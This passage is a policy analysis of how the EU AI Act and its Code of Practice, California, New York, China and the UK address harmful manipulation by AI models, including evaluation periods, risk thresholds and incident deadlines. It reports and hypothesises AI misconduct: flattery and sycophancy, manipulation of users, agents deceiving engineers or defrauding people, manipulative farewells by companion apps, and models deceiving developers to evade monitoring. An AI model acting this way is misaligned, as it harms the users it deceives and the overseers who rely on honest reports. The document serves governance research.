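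The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, which may be too short for some tests of manipulation. Velez and colleagues' test of covert persuasion lasted eight weeks, or 40 business days.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless, again, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This access would help them separate a model's ability to manipulate from its tendency to do so, which Dementaviciute and colleagues could do only partly with released models.

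The company next decides whether the risk is acceptable. For harmful manipulation, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It may also consider the model's propensity to manipulate, but the Code doesn't require this. A company could therefore follow the Code with a threshold that ignores how often a model manipulates people, and Model A, described earlier, could stay below that threshold.

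The decision must include a safety margin for errors in the tests. Suppose a company sets its tier at 20 extra people in 100 changing their minds. In its study, 50% of chatbot users and 35% of a comparison group change their minds, so the estimated effect is 15 in 100.

| People in each group | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 in 100 | 5 to 25 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 15 in 100 | 11 to 19 in 100 |

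The smaller study leaves a serious possibility that the model has reached the tier, while the larger one gives fairly good evidence that it has not. The Code does not specify how to calculate the margin, but a company with only the smaller study would struggle to justify a confident conclusion.

The company sends the AI Office a report with all relevant results, an explanation of how it scored them and at least five random samples from each evaluation. It also sends an unredacted copy of its framework. The office should therefore be able to check claims that the public cannot, such as Google's statement that a model was well below its alert threshold. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

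### Updates, monitoring and incidents

The Code deals with updates better than Google's framework does. A company must revise its report if a change in the model's propensities seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, even if the model is no more capable than before. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the update. These rules could cover an update like the one to GPT-4o, but only if the company's tests detect the change, and OpenAI's tests did not.

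The Code also covers a company's own use of a model, which Google's manipulation threshold largely leaves out. If staff relied on a persuasive model to help oversee other models, the company would have to describe that use in its report.

Companies must keep monitoring a model after release, including in their own products. The Code's examples of suitable methods include collecting user feedback, which would have been little help with GPT-4o's flattery. More promising examples include supporting independent research and analysing conversations in ways that protect privacy.

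The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. Manipulation is not a separate category, so the last column gives hypothetical cases in which it could lead to a report.

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An agent deceives an engineer into shutting down a power station |
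| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | An agent talks an employee into revealing a password |
| Death | 10 days | A chatbot persuades a patient to stop taking a medicine |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | A chatbot confirms a user's delusions, and the user needs hospital treatment |

A model can cause an incident indirectly, so a company could not avoid reporting a death just because the patient made the final decision. But small changes in the beliefs of millions of people might never produce a reportable incident.

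### How the AI Office is preparing

In February 2026, the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce discussed manipulation scenarios in March. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the office explained how companies could use data on real conversations to assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This guidance is useful for emergent manipulation because Sharma and colleagues found patterns in real conversations that would be hard to reproduce in a short test.

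The same meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further with a model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The office emphasised that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If companies applied them to manipulation, each could cite the others' persuasive chatbots to justify releasing its own.

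The AI Office is also paying for its own tests. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts the budget at €9.08 million across six contracts, the fourth of which covers harmful manipulation. Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors are to run workshops with the office to produce scenarios and thresholds, build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use, and carry out more complex tests on request.

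FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, is a subcontractor on the manipulation contract and will try to provoke harmful behaviour from models. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), does not name the lead contractor. FAR.AI's researchers developed the Attempt to Persuade Eval, so they have relevant experience, though mainly with models told to persuade.

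The budget is a serious limitation. If the six contracts were of equal size, the one for manipulation would be worth about €1.5 million. By the earlier estimate, detecting a 2-point change across nine experiments would cost about £1 million in participants' wages for a single model. The office will therefore probably have to rely mostly on automated tests and companies' own trials.

Evaluations that give better insight into a risk may also need more time, data, computing power or access, according to the European Commission's summary of a paper by researchers at its AI Office and Joint Research Centre. Evaluators could save money by running cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only where the cheap ones raise concern. But this works only if the cheap tests can detect the problem, and in Williams and colleagues' experiments the standard tests often could not.

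The office may also need people who know how to run experiments on human behaviour, since designing a good persuasion trial requires that expertise. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

### The ban on manipulative systems

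Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain AI systems outright, whether or not they use an advanced model. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

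The words "or the effect" mean that the distortion need not be intentional. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was narrower, banning subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. The final Act's recitals state that a company need not have intended the harm either. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which suggests that the word "purposefully" does not require a human purpose.

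A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies to effects as well as objectives, and it does not require a purposefully manipulative technique. Jiang and colleagues' chatbots, which used customers' money troubles to sell them worse options, could fall under it if the harm was significant. It is less clear whether the ban protects the gullible users in Williams and colleagues' study, because it does not list gullibility as a vulnerability.

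Whether the bank's customer suffered significant harm would depend largely on how much she lost. An unsuitable investment that used up most of her savings would probably qualify, but a slightly higher fee probably would not. It would also be hard to prosecute a companion app for keeping people talking for an extra minute, unless the repeated minutes added up to more serious harm.

Article 5 covers emergent manipulation more clearly than the Code does, but it does not require companies to run persuasion tests before release. To enforce it, someone has to notice the manipulation and show that it impaired people's decisions. The maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, is higher than for breaches of the model rules.

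The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office enforces the rules for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, which would include a bank's chatbot built on another company's model. Gao reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

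New transparency rules took effect in August 2026 alongside these enforcement powers. Chatbots must now tell people they are dealing with AI. This could help the landlord in the earlier example realise that no person wrote the emails, but not that the rival offer was invented.

### The compliance documents of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Code gives companies a reason to address manipulation even if their voluntary frameworks leave it out. OpenAI, for example, leaves persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework but lists harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework.

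OpenAI's framework and the Code don't necessarily contradict each other, because OpenAI chose the risks in its framework using its own five criteria, while the Code names the risks that a signatory must assess. But OpenAI now has to give the AI Office measurable tiers for a risk that it no longer tracks under its own framework. A test of whether ChatGPT helps propagandists might be enough under the narrow reading, but under the broad reading, OpenAI's existing tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance would also be relevant evidence.

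Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's law. The announcement listed weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic still has to assess harmful manipulation for the AI Office, whichever document it uses. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic does not test for manipulation, but readers of the announcement could not learn what manipulation result would stop a release.

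### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 requires frameworks that cover "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert help with weapons, evading the control of the developer or user, or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

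Manipulation is not on the list, but one of those crimes is theft by false pretence. The law could therefore cover an agent that defrauded people on its own initiative, but might not cover the same agent under that heading if a human scammer directed it closely. Google's manipulation threshold roughly reverses this emphasis, focusing more on people misusing a model than on a model acting on its own.

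The damage threshold is so high that it excludes most cases. An agent that stole $50,000 from each victim would have to defraud more than 20,000 people in one incident to meet it. A chatbot that slowly made many users dependent on it would not qualify.

Developers must also report when one of their models deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This requirement covers part of the threat from misaligned models, but it protects the developer's oversight rather than the customer.

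New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was later amended and now largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It does not add a separate category for manipulation.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's internet regulator has addressed emotional manipulation much more directly. Its draft rules of December 2025 covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft prohibited providers from using "emotional traps" or misleading information to induce users to make unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control or dependence a design goal.

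The draft also required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and emotional companions to let users leave easily. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found could well have broken the rule about leaving. Providers also had to carry out a safety assessment once they reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

These rules concern how a product treats its users, so they fit companion apps better than a threshold for catastrophic risk does. An inspector can check whether a reminder appears after two hours without measuring anyone's beliefs. But the ban on designing for dependence doesn't cover a company that optimises for something else, such as approval, and creates dependence as a side effect. The ban on emotional traps could help to cover such cases if the authorities applied it to behaviour a model had learned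 by itself.

### The UK's research institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body with no power to fine companies. It contributed to *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, which estimates how much more persuasive a model becomes when someone tries to make it so. Regulators need such an estimate to set thresholds.

The institute has also surveyed British people about their emotional use of AI. About a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, according to its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The survey does not show that any chatbot manipulated them, but it helps estimate how many people a fault in a popular model could reach.

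Unlike the AI Office, the institute relies on agreements with developers for access to models before release. If it found a dangerously manipulative model, it could warn the developer and the government but could not order the developer to withdraw it.
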